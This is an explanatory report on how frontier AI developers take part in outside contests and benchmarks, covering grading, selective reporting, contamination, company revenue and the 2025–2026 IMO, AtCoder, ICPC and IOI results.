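# Frontier AI developers in outside contests and benchmarks

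## What counts as taking part, and what is at stake commercially

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the best current level, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. People outside these companies write many of the problems used to test the models, including olympiad mathematics, programming tasks, abstract puzzles, protein structures and software with hidden flaws. Universities, nonprofits, government agencies and start-ups run the tests. Some offer prizes, but these are tiny compared with the tens of billions of dollars a year that the leading developers now earn, so prize money is unlikely to be why they take part. The developers' names are still associated with many of the best-known contests, though the word "participation" covers arrangements that have little in common.

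### Outside contests and in-house tests

An outside contest differs from a developer's own test in who sets the problems, who runs the system, who grades the answers and who decides when the result comes out. Most real cases fall between a pure outside contest, where the organiser does all of this, and a pure in-house test, where the company does.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind each claimed five correct answers out of six on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) exam, a contest for secondary-school pupils, according to a TechCrunch report carried by BusinessGhana. Google DeepMind had the organisers grade its answers and waited for their approval before announcing its result. OpenAI hired three former IMO medallists as graders and announced its result two days before Google DeepMind did. The mathematics may have been equally good, but readers of OpenAI's claim had to trust graders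 OpenAI had picked. OpenAI's result was therefore a self-test, which is a developer's own run on contest problems, graded by the developer or by people it chose.

Control over publication matters at least as much as control over grading, and it is easier to overlook. Suppose, with invented figures, that five developers each have an independent 30% chance of a gold-medal score on an exam, and that each tries it in private and announces only a success. The public then has about an 83% chance (1 − 0.7⁵) of hearing about at least one gold medal and no chance of hearing about a failure. Publishing good results and withholding bad ones is called selective reporting, and honest grading does not prevent it. A company gives up this control over publication when it enters a contest openly, under rules that let the organiser publish its results.

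### Benchmarks, contamination and harnesses

A contest usually happens once, on new problems, and ends in a ranking. A benchmark is a standing set of tasks with a scoring rule, which testers reuse to compare this year's models with last year's. Reuse also makes a benchmark less reliable over time. Developers train their models on enormous quantities of text, and if that text includes the test problems or their answers, a model can score well by recalling them. This is called contamination, and it can happen without any cheating if the training text includes a web page that discusses the problems.

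Contest organisers can write new problems, which no existing model can have seen in training. Benchmark organisers can keep a held-out set of test problems that developers never receive for training. The ARC Prize Foundation, the nonprofit behind the ARC-AGI series of abstract-reasoning tests, counts a score as verified only if it has measured the score itself on its own hidden problems. ARC Prize says it also has this rule because the scores that developers or third parties report differ in choice of data, prompting methods and much else, so they cannot be compared fairly.

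Even a held-out set is not perfectly safe. If a model runs only on its developer's computers, the organiser must send the questions there to test it and trust the developer not to keep them.

Scores also depend on the harness, the software around a model during a test. It controls what the model sees, what it remembers between steps and which tools it may use. A test result therefore reflects both the model and the harness, and two honest testers can get different scores from the same model. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, for example, keeps separate entries for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro when used through the web app and through the application programming interface (API), which lets customers' own software send requests to a model.

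### Seven roles

The table sets out the roles that a developer can have. The examples are only pointers.

| Role | What the developer does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Entrant | Submits a system under the organiser's rules and accepts the organiser's result | DeepMind entered its AlphaFold system in CASP, a blind test of protein-structure prediction, in 2018 and 2020 |
| Exhibition entrant | Runs a system beside a human contest, with a separate ranking | OpenAI ran a program beside the human finalists at a 2025 final of AtCoder, a Japanese programming-contest organiser |
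| Submitter for verification | Asks an organiser to measure its model on the held-out set | A developer approaches ARC Prize for a verified ARC-AGI score |
| Subject of tests | Opens its model to the public, and outsiders test it through that public interface | Epoch AI runs its own evaluations of models on sale |
| Self-tester | Runs the contest problems itself and chooses the graders | OpenAI on the 2025 IMO problems |
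| Supplier of model credits | Gives contestants or organisers free use of its models | Anthropic, Google and OpenAI supplied teams in the AI Cyber Challenge of DARPA, the US defence research agency |
| Funder | Pays towards a contest or benchmark | Five AI labs gave money for the development of ARC-AGI-3 |

These roles differ most in how much the developer stands to lose. Entrants and exhibition entrants can both lose in public. A company that submits a model for verification runs a smaller risk, since it can first run the public tasks itself and approach the organiser once the results look good. A self-tester can choose not to publish a failure. The subject of tests may do badly in public, but it has spent no staff time on them and did not decide to compete. Funders and suppliers of credits do not enter their own models for ranking, although a supplier's reputation may rise or fall somewhat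 with how well the contestants do using its model.

Whether frontier developers "still take part" depends heavily on which roles count. Participation looks healthy if funding is included, but the list of developers is much shorter when limited to those that enter under somebody else's rules.

The roles also overlap. Epoch AI's data include entries for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5 Pro marked "pre-release", which suggests that OpenAI gave access before launch and was more than a passive subject of tests. A lab that pays for ARC-AGI-3 may also want a good score on it, which is a conflict of interest. ARC Prize states that donations do not affect testing or scoring, and it has recruited a panel of academics to audit its procedure.

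### Revenue

Anthropic has the firmest figures because it had to disclose its finances before selling shares to the public. It filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on October 26 and began trading in November at a valuation of $2 trillion, after raising $81.3 billion, according to *Anthropic's IPO* (2026).

AI companies most like to quote their run rate, which is current revenue scaled up to a full year, for instance one month's sales times twelve. Anthropic disclosed a run rate of about $71 billion on September 30 and about $81 billion a month later, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Run-Rate Revenue Jumps $10B To $81B*. Both figures are extrapolations rather than a year's actual revenue. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* puts the company's revenue at $16.96 billion for the third quarter of 2026 and $33.24 billion for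 the first nine months. Four times the third-quarter revenue is about $68 billion, slightly below the September run rate, as one would expect of a company whose sales were rising during the quarter.

OpenAI has disclosed much less. Its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, gave a run rate of more than $20 billion for the end of 2025, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI’s annualised revenue crosses $40 billion as AI growth accelerates*. The later figures are unconfirmed press reports based on unnamed sources. Bloomberg reported a run rate above $40 billion in August, and at the end of September Axios reported almost $70 billion. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Annualized Revenue Nears $70 Billion Amid Enterprise Growth* (2026) repeats the Axios figure.

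That last number was apparently a mistake. OpenAI's run rate in September was nearer $50 billion, according to Business Today's *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap*. OpenAI had told investors that its revenue had grown by 70%, and they applied that to the August figure of $40 billion to get $68 billion. They wrongly assumed that OpenAI calculates annualised revenue the way Anthropic does. Any ranking of the two companies by run rate therefore needs care, and Fortune (2026) gave the same caution about the figures in August.

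Run rates of this kind are of little use for judging the other developers, because Google DeepMind and xAI belong to larger companies and Meta gets most of its revenue from advertising.

### Seven weeks at the top

These revenues depend on a technical lead that changes hands often. Epoch AI measures it with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines more than 50 benchmarks into one score per model. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for 352 days after its release in March 2023, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it on February 29, 2024. From then through June 2026, 17 models held the top place, starting with Claude 3 Opus, for a median of about seven weeks each. Of these, OpenAI's o1 led the longest, at 98 days.

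The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead changed hands 17 times. That is fair for models, but it overstates the turnover among companies, because a developer's new model often replaced its own old one. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days before OpenAI's o1 overtook it. In 2025, OpenAI's o3-pro took the lead on June 10, followed by GPT-5 on August 7 and, going by Epoch AI's release dates and scores, GPT-5 Pro on October 7. Epoch AI counts three leaders there, but OpenAI had already led for almost four months when GPT-5 Pro took over.

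The count also treats a model as a new leader if its estimated score is higher by any amount. GPT-5 Pro stands at 150.48 and GPT-5 at 150.00, a gap far inside the margin of error. Small gaps can also reverse. In June 2026 ProPakistani reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had passed OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro by one point, but Epoch AI's later analysis puts GPT-5.5 Pro ahead by about a third of a point. Epoch AI refits the index as it adds models and benchmarks, and old scores shift a little each time. The index also uses scores that developers report themselves, so the ranking is not wholly external, although it looks that way.

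Even allowing for all this, later leads have been much shorter than GPT-4's year in first place. Epoch AI notes that counting only statistically significant changes would moderately lengthen several of these leads. In a separate analysis, it found that US developers had built every model at the index's frontier since 2023, and that Chinese models were seven months behind on average. A leading developer faces pressure mostly from two or three companies it knows well.

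### Why a short lead makes time and publicity valuable

A brief technical lead matters more to Anthropic because many of its customers do not sign long contracts. Grandhi (2026), in *Anthropic IPO puts mission-first capitalism to the test*, notes that they pay largely by usage and can cut back as competing models improve. He also reports that models less than six months old brought in more than 80% of the company's revenue in the September quarter. A developer therefore has to keep replacing its main product, and a delay of a few weeks takes away sales from the period when the product would have earned most.

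Anthropic's spending commitments make delay worse. NDTV Profit puts them at about $900.9 billion in total, with $70.7 billion due in the twelve months after September 30, 2026. The amount due in those twelve months is not far below the company's entire annual revenue run rate at the time. To recoup such spending, Anthropic needs annual revenue in the hundreds of billions of dollars, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*.

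This is what makes staff time valuable. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September and reported more than $6.6 million of revenue per employee over the preceding twelve months. At that average, ten people working on a contest for a month correspond to about $5.5 million of revenue. This estimate is crude, because revenue per employee doesn't directly measure the value of another month of research, and contest work may improve the product anyway. Time is perhaps a better measure, since two weeks of a key team's attention is more than a quarter of the median stay at the top. Developers are also racing in the research itself. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the filing as a plan to have AI systems improve AI systems, and as claiming that the company will lose to its rivals if it fails at this. On that reading, the researchers best able to prepare a contest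 entry are the ones the company can least spare.

Publicity is also more valuable when the best model changes every couple of months, because buyers cannot rely on past reputation and need a quick sign of who is ahead now. ARC Prize observes that organisations want its scores for product launches and, in the case of young start-ups, for raising money. According to TechCrunch's report on the IMO, AI developers are competing to be seen as ahead, which affects hiring, and many AI researchers come from competitive mathematics and so care about that contest more than most.

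The revenue such attention brings is much less certain. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (June 2, 2026) put Anthropic ahead of OpenAI in the AI race, largely because of its early focus on business customers. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro was the most capable model that day by Epoch AI's figures, so a company can evidently lead in sales without having the top model on Epoch AI's index. Axios also warned that Anthropic's commercial lead could be fleeting and wrote that momentum "matters at the margins". The same seems roughly true of a good contest result, which is worth having but isn't what most customers are paying for.

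A result also has to come at a useful time. An olympiad takes place on a fixed date, whether or not a developer has a model ready, and a rival may release something better before the organisers finish grading. A developer can, however, run its own tests in the week of a launch.

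## The International Mathematical Olympiad, 2025 and 2026

In July 2025 Google DeepMind and OpenAI both tested experimental models on the International Mathematical Olympiad problems. Google DeepMind had its model's answers officially marked, while OpenAI ran its own test, so comparing the two gives an unusually clear view of the benefits and drawbacks of official entry.

### How the olympiad marks a proof

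More than 100 countries send teams of six secondary-school pupils to the olympiad. On each of two days, contestants have four and a half hours to solve three problems, working alone with pen and paper. A complete solution earns seven points, so the maximum is 42. Every solution has to be a proof, an argument that holds at each step, and a correct final answer alone is not enough. The medal cutoffs change every year. At the 2025 olympiad on Australia's Sunshine Coast, gold required 35 points. Of the 630 contestants, 67 reached it, according to Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025).

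The olympiad calls its graders coordinators. vEnhance (2025), who did the job in both years, describes their procedure in *IMO 2024 and 2025*. The coordinators for a problem first solve it themselves. Then, before seeing any pupil's work, they must write a marking scheme that fixes how many points each kind of partial progress earns. For one problem in 2024, the first draft took most of a day. After the exam, the coordinators and the leaders of the national teams read the scripts separately, then meet to agree on each score. The leader makes the best honest case for the pupil, and the coordinators try to hold every country to the same standard.

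An AI company cannot easily copy the olympiad's marking. Three weeks before the 2025 olympiad closed, Joseph Myers pointed out in an online discussion about marking AI answers that the marking schemes are not public (Myers and Buzzard, 2025). He wrote that a developer that wanted marks comparable with the pupils' should therefore have asked the organisers some time ago to have coordinators mark its scripts after the human ones.

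Some developers did make arrangements, though these were loose. The Sizzle's *World student math competition disses OpenAI over AI claims* (2025) reports that the organisers invited AI companies to try the pupils' problems for the first time in 2025. The olympiad's closing statement, quoted in *Where have the International Math Olympiad Gold Medallists Ended up*, describes a fringe event at which selected companies presented their work to students. No formal agreements or regulations governed AI participation, according to *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator*, so "official entry" in 2025 was much less clearly defined for companies than for pupils.

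### July 2025 by date

Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, wrote that the organisers had emailed the company about two months earlier to invite it to a version of the olympiad in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. OpenAI declined because it was working on general reasoning in ordinary language. Brown added that nobody had approached it about a natural-language option. Willison collected these posts in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, and they give only OpenAI's account. Google DeepMind did enter in natural language, so that option was open to at least one company by July, and Brown did not claim that OpenAI had asked for it.

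The companies cooperating with the olympiad met its representatives in person on July 16 and agreed to announce nothing before July 28, according to Mikhail Samin, who runs the nonprofit AI Governance and Safety Institute. He was relaying what others had told him.

The closing ceremony took place on Saturday, July 19. Brown put OpenAI's announcement at about 1 a.m. in California, which was 6 p.m. on the Sunshine Coast. Alexander Wei, another OpenAI researcher, posted that an experimental model had reached gold-medal level. It had read the official problem statements and written its proofs in two 4.5-hour sessions, without tools or internet access. OpenAI's three graders had marked each proof independently, then agreed unanimously on the scores. The model earned 35 points by solving Problems 1 to 5 and gave no solution to Problem 6. OpenAI published the proofs.

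A volunteer grader recalls in *IMO 2025* (2025) that employees of another AI company brought laptops to graders at the celebratory dinner that evening and asked them to mark their model's solutions on the spot. A coordinator saw the same thing at the closing party and presumed that the companies were in a hurry to publish (*A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator*). Neither names a company.

Google DeepMind announced its result on Monday, July 21. It also scored 35 points, on the same five problems. Its model was an advanced version of Gemini Deep Think, a mode in which Gemini explores several lines of reasoning at once and can combine them. Google had trained it further on theorem-proving data, given it a collection of good solutions to mathematics problems, and added general tips on olympiad problems to its instructions. In 2024 the company had earned a silver-medal score with specialised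 systems, but people had to translate the problems into formal language by hand, and the systems took up to three days to solve some of them. The 2025 model worked from the problems as written and finished within the time allowed.

### What the organisers asked for

The public posts are timestamped, but the organisers' private requests are much harder to establish because every account of them is second-hand or comes from an interested party.

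Harmonic, a start-up that builds AI for mathematics and took part officially, reported that the organisers had asked for a delay of about a week. In a post that appears in the online discussion *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*, Samin likewise says, citing a friend, that the olympiad asked AI companies to wait a week after the closing ceremony so as not to take attention from the pupils.

Brown described a shorter wait. He wrote that OpenAI spoke with an IMO board member before publishing, and that it held the result until after the award ceremony, as the member asked. He said no one requested a later date.

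Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, replied without naming OpenAI. He wrote that Google had not announced its results on the Friday because it respected the board's original request that all AI labs wait until independent experts had verified the results and the students had received the acclaim they deserved. He did not say how many days the labs were meant to wait, but he said Google now had permission to publish. If July 28 was the agreed date, the organisers must have let Google publish a week early.

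These accounts can all be true. A request made to the companies at a meeting might not have reached a company that was not there, and a single board member may have asked for less than the board had. A person involved in the olympiad gave Samin a similar explanation, suggesting that, barring a serious miscommunication, OpenAI had in effect chosen not to cooperate and so might not have known of any ground rules. Hassabis's phrase "all AI labs" is harder to reconcile with this, because if the board did address every lab, OpenAI should have heard. The text of the request and a list of its recipients would settle the question, but none of the statements includes them.

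A smaller dispute concerned whether OpenAI had waited for the ceremony before making its announcement. CCStartup's *OpenAI jumps gun on International Math Olympiad gold medal announcement* (2025) reports that a coordinator told Samin it had not. Brown's timing is better supported, because the volunteer grader, who was at the event and thought poorly of OpenAI's conduct, puts the announcement within an hour after the students received their medals.

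Samin also relayed a coordinator's view that the olympiad's jury and coordinators generally found the announcement "rude and inappropriate". Mashable (2025) treated this as hearsay. It had a screenshot of a similar comment under Joseph Myers's name, but Myers had not publicly confirmed that it was genuine. The volunteer grader's complaint is firmer evidence that graders were annoyed because it is first-hand, though it comes from only one person. He thought the students deserved the attention to themselves for much longer than an hour, and he saw other companies rush out their results after the first did.

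Whatever the board asked for, Google missed the first headlines because it waited. Willison wrote that OpenAI had beaten Google on publicity. He also repeated a rumour that Google's own publicity department had caused the delay, but withdrew it after Hassabis's post.

### What official marking covered

The olympiad's president, Gregor Dolinar, confirmed Google's result but not OpenAI's. Dawn reported that Google quoted him as confirming a score of 35 out of 42 and saying that the graders found the solutions clear, precise and mostly easy to follow. In a statement about the AI results generally, however, Dolinar said that the IMO "cannot validate the methods", such as how much computing power was used, whether a human was involved and whether anyone could reproduce the results.

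Two people who marked scripts that year doubted that the grading could be called "official". In *IMO 2025*, the volunteer grader calls claims of official grading "misrepresentations at best", because asking a couple of coordinators for their opinion is very different from marking through channels that all the olympiad's officials have endorsed. *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* makes a similar point about what happened at the party. A grader reading from a stranger's laptop has none of the elements of real coordination, which include confidential marking schemes, the team leaders' arguments, and discussion among coordinators to keep the marks consistent.

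Neither of them mentions Google by name. On whether the olympiad endorsed Google's 35 points, I think Dolinar's confirmation deserves more weight than their general warnings.

 How the coordinators arrived at the figure is less clear.

The second coordinator also raised a problem of transparency. Pupils' marks are published even when they score zero on a problem, but no such rule bound the companies. A company could therefore have withheld poor marks even under official grading.

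OpenAI's self-test was better than a bare claim because both companies published their proofs, which any competent mathematician could read. One commenter on the coordinator's note checked both companies' answers to Problems 1, 4 and 5 and expected full marks for all of them, even though OpenAI's answer to Problem 4 was roundabout. Publishing the proofs makes up for much of what is missing when a company picks its own graders, but it doesn't show the conditions under which the model worked.

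### Tao's objection

Terence Tao, one of the best-known living mathematicians, attended the 2025 olympiad and objected to this gap. He asked readers to imagine a team leader who changes the format for the six pupils. The leader might give them days instead of hours, reword the problems, or let them use textbooks, computer algebra and the internet. The pupils might work together on each problem, with the leader steering them away from dead ends. The leader might then hand in only the best of their six solutions or, if none was any good, withdraw the team without anyone noticing it had taken part.

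In every case the students would still have written the solutions. But Tao argued that a team that might not reach bronze under normal conditions could reliably reach gold under some of these conditions. He concluded that one should be wary of simple comparisons between AI models, or between models and contestants, unless somebody other than the competing teams sets the test method. He would not comment on self-reported results if the company had not disclosed its method before the competition, and said he had no single result in mind.

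The objection applies to both companies, though not equally. Google disclosed that its model used parallel reasoning, which is somewhat like pupils pooling their work, and that it was given general hints. OpenAI said less about its set-up. According to Axios, it decided to try the olympiad problems after seeing how the model did on related tasks, so it also chose when to test the model.

The results of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was on public sale at the time, show how much conditions can matter. *MathArena* (2025), an academic project that tests models on newly published competition problems, found that public models scored below 40%, or less than 17 points, on the 2025 olympiad. Other researchers got Gemini 2.5 Pro to solve the first five problems, which would be worth 35 points. Their prompts included hints that would also help a contestant, such as to try induction on Problem 1 and analytic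 geometry on Problem 2.

Tao's point does less to undermine the broader claim that AI had become good at olympiad mathematics. Most pupils would still score close to zero with extra time and a few hints. If the companies described their conditions truthfully, their models wrote five correct proofs without tools, which is not trivial in any format. His doubts matter most when ranking the two models or comparing them with the pupils.

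The 2025 problems were poorly suited to ranking AI models, because two models of quite different strength could both have scored 35 points. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI systems could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than anything they had solved. The pupils' results show the same gap. Forty-five of them tied on 35 points, according to vEnhance, and Willison notes that only six of the 630 got full marks on Problem 6.

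According to Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, three people worked for two months on OpenAI's result, drawing on years of research by others at the company. Staff time would not have been much of an obstacle to official entry, which mainly required OpenAI to ask earlier and announce later.

### The 2026 results

Shanghai hosted the next olympiad from July 10 to 21, 2026, with 666 contestants from 117 countries. Seven scored 42, and the gold cutoff fell to 29 points.

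The first AI results came from two Chinese companies, the telecoms and electronics group Huawei and the social media company Xiaohongshu, known in English as RedNote. Each announced a perfect score. Huawei's system was called Celia and Xiaohongshu's model was called dots-note-3.0, according to the AFP report *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* (The Straits Times, 2026). Both were exhibition entries, outside the pupils' contest and its ranking.

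The conditions seem to have been tighter than in 2025. Companies received the problems only after the pupils had sat the exam, and had to submit within a time limit. Xiaohongshu said that the rules banned all human intervention during the test. Asharq Al-Awsat's *نموذجا ذكاء اصطناعي صينيان يحلّان مسائل أولمبياد الرياضيات بلا خطأ* (2026) adds that this covered giving hints, editing answers and choosing among several solutions. Hints and human selection were both on Tao's list. The ban would still allow a system to generate many attempts and pick one itself. Neither company had published enough about its computing power or number of attempts for outsiders to compare them.

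Xiaohongshu said that it submitted its answers to the organisers and that they marked them, but the AFP report quotes no organiser in support. The evidence for Huawei's announced full score is even weaker. Asharq Al-Awsat describes a separate assessment of both companies' solutions, but only Xiaohongshu explicitly said that the olympiad marked its answers. Google's 2025 score is therefore better supported than either perfect score in 2026, since Google could quote the olympiad's president.

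It is unclear whether OpenAI, Google or Anthropic entered in 2026. Within days of the closing, AFP reported that Huawei and Xiaohongshu were the first to announce results and expected that others might follow. The lack of an announcement at that stage is weak evidence that a company did not enter, and a company could also have entered without disclosing a disappointing score. Still, the early claims of success came from outside the small group of leading US developers.

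### Public models on the 2026 problems

Outsiders still tested the leading US models on the 2026 exam. Deedy Das, a partner at the investment firm Menlo Ventures, wrote on LinkedIn that he had tried the problems on four models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, the start-up Axiom Math and China's Moonshot AI, and that all four had scored 42.

For *DeepSeek wins IMO Gold on 12 cents* (2026), Cline, which makes a coding agent, ran eight models through its own software. It gave each model a problem, a single instruction to submit its strongest complete solution, and no tools except one for submitting. Two other models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5, marked the proofs on the olympiad's scale of 0 to 7 without knowing which model had written them. Gemini 3.1 Pro settled disagreements.

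| Model | Developer | Best score (of 42) | Price of best run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 42 | $3.23 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 41 | $17.20 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | 35 | $5.13 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | DeepSeek | 30 | $0.12 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | 30 | $0.48 |
| MiMo V2.5 Pro | Xiaomi | 30 | $1.07 |
| GLM 5.2 | Z.ai | 21 | $2.39 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B A3B | Alibaba | 16 | $0.23 |

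The evaluation cost more than the listed prices. Cline made several attempts with every model and kept the best score on each problem, but it lists the price of only the best run. It also fixed faults in its software during the evaluation to give every model its best chance. Keeping the best of several attempts is one of the practices on Tao's list, and it means that a model's total may combine answers from different attempts. A single 12-cent run of DeepSeek V4 Flash therefore might not score 30 points.

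DeepSeek's gold is less certain than the perfect score at the top of the table. DeepSeek V4 Flash and GLM 5.2 both got full marks on problems 1, 4 and 5, which are worth 21 points. DeepSeek's other nine points were all partial credit and put it one point above the cutoff. The coordinators' confidential marking schemes and long discussions matter most for partial credit, and Cline's AI graders had to use their own rubric. Slightly stricter grading of two incomplete proofs would have put DeepSeek below the cutoff. The top scores depend less on such judgements, and Cline links to other groups that also got 42 with GPT-5.6 Sol, under different settings.

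Kimi K3 scored 35 in Cline's test and 42 in Das's. The tests used different software and marking, so the gap is weak evidence about the model, but it equals the seven points available for a whole problem.

Even with a generous allowance for error, public models' scores had risen considerably since 2025, when *MathArena* found that none scored above 40%. The problems vary in difficulty from year to year, so the scores are not strictly comparable. But by the summer of 2026, an outsider could run OpenAI's public model on the olympiad problems for a few dollars and get a perfect score, so OpenAI had little to gain from entering.

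## Programming contests: AtCoder, ICPC and IOI

An OpenAI model came second in a programming contest in Tokyo three days before the company announced its self-test on the mathematics olympiad. OpenAI had agreed to follow the Tokyo organiser's rules and to have the model's score shown on a public scoreboard.

Grading causes fewer arguments in programming contests than in mathematics contests, where graders must decide how much an incomplete proof is worth. In programming, the organiser's computer runs each submitted program on hidden test data and returns a score. The organiser sees much less of what happens before a submission, when an AI system may write and discard thousands of programs, so most disagreements are about computing power and supervision.

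### AtCoder's 2025 final

The AtCoder World Tour Finals take place in Tokyo every year and have two divisions. In the algorithm division, contestants write efficient programs that compute exact answers to hard mathematical problems. In the heuristic division, everyone works on the same open-ended task, and the highest-scoring program wins. AtCoder invites 12 people to each division based on their results the year before and pays for their flights and hotels.

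AtCoder named OpenAI in its notice of the 2025 finals as a sponsor and as the human finalists' opponent in an exhibition match called "Humans vs AI". The 10-hour match took place on July 16 in the heuristic division. The rules in AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2025 Heuristic* required at least five minutes between submissions, which allowed about 120 over the match. AtCoder based the final ranking on test data that it had not used for the live scoreboard. These rules made it hard to win by submitting many guesses, but contestants could still test programs privately, which an AI can do much faster than a person.

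Przemysław Dębiak, a Polish programmer who competes as Psyho, beat OpenAI's model by about 9.5% and won 500,000 yen. Government Technology's *Can humans prevail against AI in coding competitions?* gives the scores as 1,812,272,558,909 and 1,654,675,725,406 points. The gap depends on how that one problem awards points, so it is a poor guide to how much better Dębiak was.

The reports describe OpenAI's model differently. heise online's *AI loses in coding duel* calls it specially adapted, while Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026) calls it an internal model trained to be especially strong at reasoning. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest*, OpenAI says it did not train its systems for particular contests. All three descriptions could be accurate if OpenAI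 adapted only the harness, but none of the reports explains what the adaptation was.

After OpenAI's model lost, a company spokesperson said that, as far as the company knew, it was the first model to finish in the top three of a premier coding or mathematics contest. The spokesperson added that such contests test how well models plan over long periods and improve their solutions by trial and error.

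OpenAI had also chosen the division that suited its models. It sponsored the algorithm final too, according to AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2025 Algorithm*, but Understanding AI reports that OpenAI's models were not yet good enough to compete in it.

### AtCoder's 2026 final

A year later OpenAI sponsored the event again and entered both divisions. AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Algorithm* and *World Tour Finals 2026 Heuristic* list the same prizes for humans: 1,000,000 yen for first place, 300,000 for second and 100,000 for third. In either division, a contestant who came first and also beat the AI would have won another 600,000 yen, the "Humanity Prevails Award", but nobody did. The award would have brought the winner's total to 1.6 million yen, more than three times the first prize in 2025.

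The heuristic final was held first, over two days. The organisers had picked a problem designed to favour humans, according to Understanding AI, but OpenAI's system won easily. Dębiak guessed that people would need at least a few more days to match its score, though he stressed that this was hard to predict. AtCoder accepted no submissions between 22:00 and 08:00. It is unclear whether the AI could keep computing during those hours, which would have given it a considerable advantage over contestants who had to sleep.

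According to AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Algorithm(Open Contest)*, the algorithm final lasted seven hours, compared with five in 2025. OpenAI's system solved all five problems for the full 8,300 points. The runner-up, who competes as tour1st, scored 4,300, the combined value of problems A (900), B (900) and D (2,500). No human solved C or E.

The AI had more trouble winning than the final score suggests. Borys Minaiev, an OpenAI researcher and former ICPC world champion, said during the livestream that in tests on earlier contests the system had typically solved everything in under an hour. It handled A, B and C in much the same way. But after two hours it had made several failed attempts on D and E, and it solved D only after about three hours. The failed attempts did not affect its place because AtCoder ranks contestants by points. Time, with five minutes added for each wrong submission,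 is used only to break ties.

Minaiev also provided most of the public information about the set-up. The system had no internet access and combined a model comparable to GPT-5.6 with a small harness for scaling up test-time computing, which is the computing power a system uses while working on a problem rather than during training. More of it lets a system try more approaches and check more of its answers. The Decoder reports no figures for the chips, the number of attempts or the cost, so outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement since 2025 came from a better model and how much from more computing power. Minaiev said that the system could not have solved most of these problems six months earlier. That suggests a better model, although he works for the company and gave no measurements.

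GPT-5.6 was due out on the Thursday of the same week, so the result was unusually relevant to a product customers could soon buy, whereas in 2025 OpenAI had entered an internal model. The overlap may have been a coincidence, since the finals are held every year and OpenAI had also taken part the year before. It doesn't show that OpenAI entered to promote the launch or chose the launch date to fit the contest.

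### The 2025 ICPC World Finals

OpenAI and Google DeepMind ran systems on the problems of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), whose 2025 World Finals took place in Baku on September 4. University teams of three share one computer and have five hours for 12 problems. A program counts only if it passes every hidden test. The top four of the 139 teams in Baku won gold medals.

OpenAI's system solved all 12 ICPC problems and Google's solved 10. According to VentureBeat, both systems competed separately from the students, under ICPC rules and the organisers' supervision.

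Google's run is the better documented. Lin and Cheng (2025) report in *Gemini achieves gold-medal level at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals* that an advanced version of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think competed live and remotely, under the organisers' guidance. It started 10 minutes after the students and had the same five hours. Several Gemini agents proposed solutions to each problem, ran code and tests, and revised their work based on all the attempts. The system solved eight problems within 45 minutes and two more within three hours. This result would have placed it second among the university teams. It solved Problem C, which no university team solved.

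OpenAI's system had the same PDF problems and time limit as the students, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest*. GPT-5 solved 11 of the 12 problems, and an experimental reasoning model solved the last one on its ninth submission. Willison (2025) quotes OpenAI's Ahmed El-Kishky as saying the models could compile and test their programs but had no internet access.

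OpenAI and Google may not have been supervised equally strictly. In an online discussion started by the programmer jonathanirvings, one commenter quoted the official wording that OpenAI was "not limited by the more restrictive Championship environment". The commenter said Google seemed to have worked in conditions close to the contest's, and suspected OpenAI of seeking an easier set-up to outshine its rival. That suspicion is speculation, and no large AI system could run on the students' single computer anyway. Still, the difference is a reason not to treat 12 against 10 as a reliable ranking of the two companies' models.

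The submission counts make it unlikely that the AIs worked out the hidden tests by submitting repeatedly, which was another worry in the discussion. A commenter who had checked the companies' posts counted one submission for each of OpenAI's first 11 problems and 17 submissions in total for Google's 10.

The ICPC, like the mathematics olympiad, vouched only for the answers. It confirmed that Google's solutions were complete and accepted, but did not review the system, the processes or the underlying model. Neither company appears to have announced a result from a later ICPC final.

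Gold-level ICPC results set their developers apart for only about six months. In March 2026 the chip maker NVIDIA reported gold-level scores on the 2025 ICPC, IOI and mathematics olympiad problems with a smaller model, which had 30 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training). *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) notes that people had thought only leading proprietary models and very large open ones could achieve such results. A test on old problems is weaker evidence than a live run, since contamination is harder to rule out.

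### The informatics olympiad with and without OpenAI

The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) is a contest for individual secondary-school pupils. They have five hours to solve three problems on each of two days. Each problem is worth up to 100 points, and a program that handles only some of the cases earns partial credit. Contestants may submit up to 50 programs per problem. About one in twelve contestants wins a gold medal.

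OpenAI's first attempt at the IOI, in 2024, used a fairly specialised system that combined coding-focused training with a hand-built procedure for choosing among solutions. It narrowly missed a bronze medal. In 2025 OpenAI's system reached gold level and would have ranked sixth against the 330 human contestants, according to OpenAI researcher Sheryl Hsu. The Decoder, which quotes her, does not report who supervised the run, so there is less public evidence for this result than for the AtCoder result, where the AI competed in an announced match.

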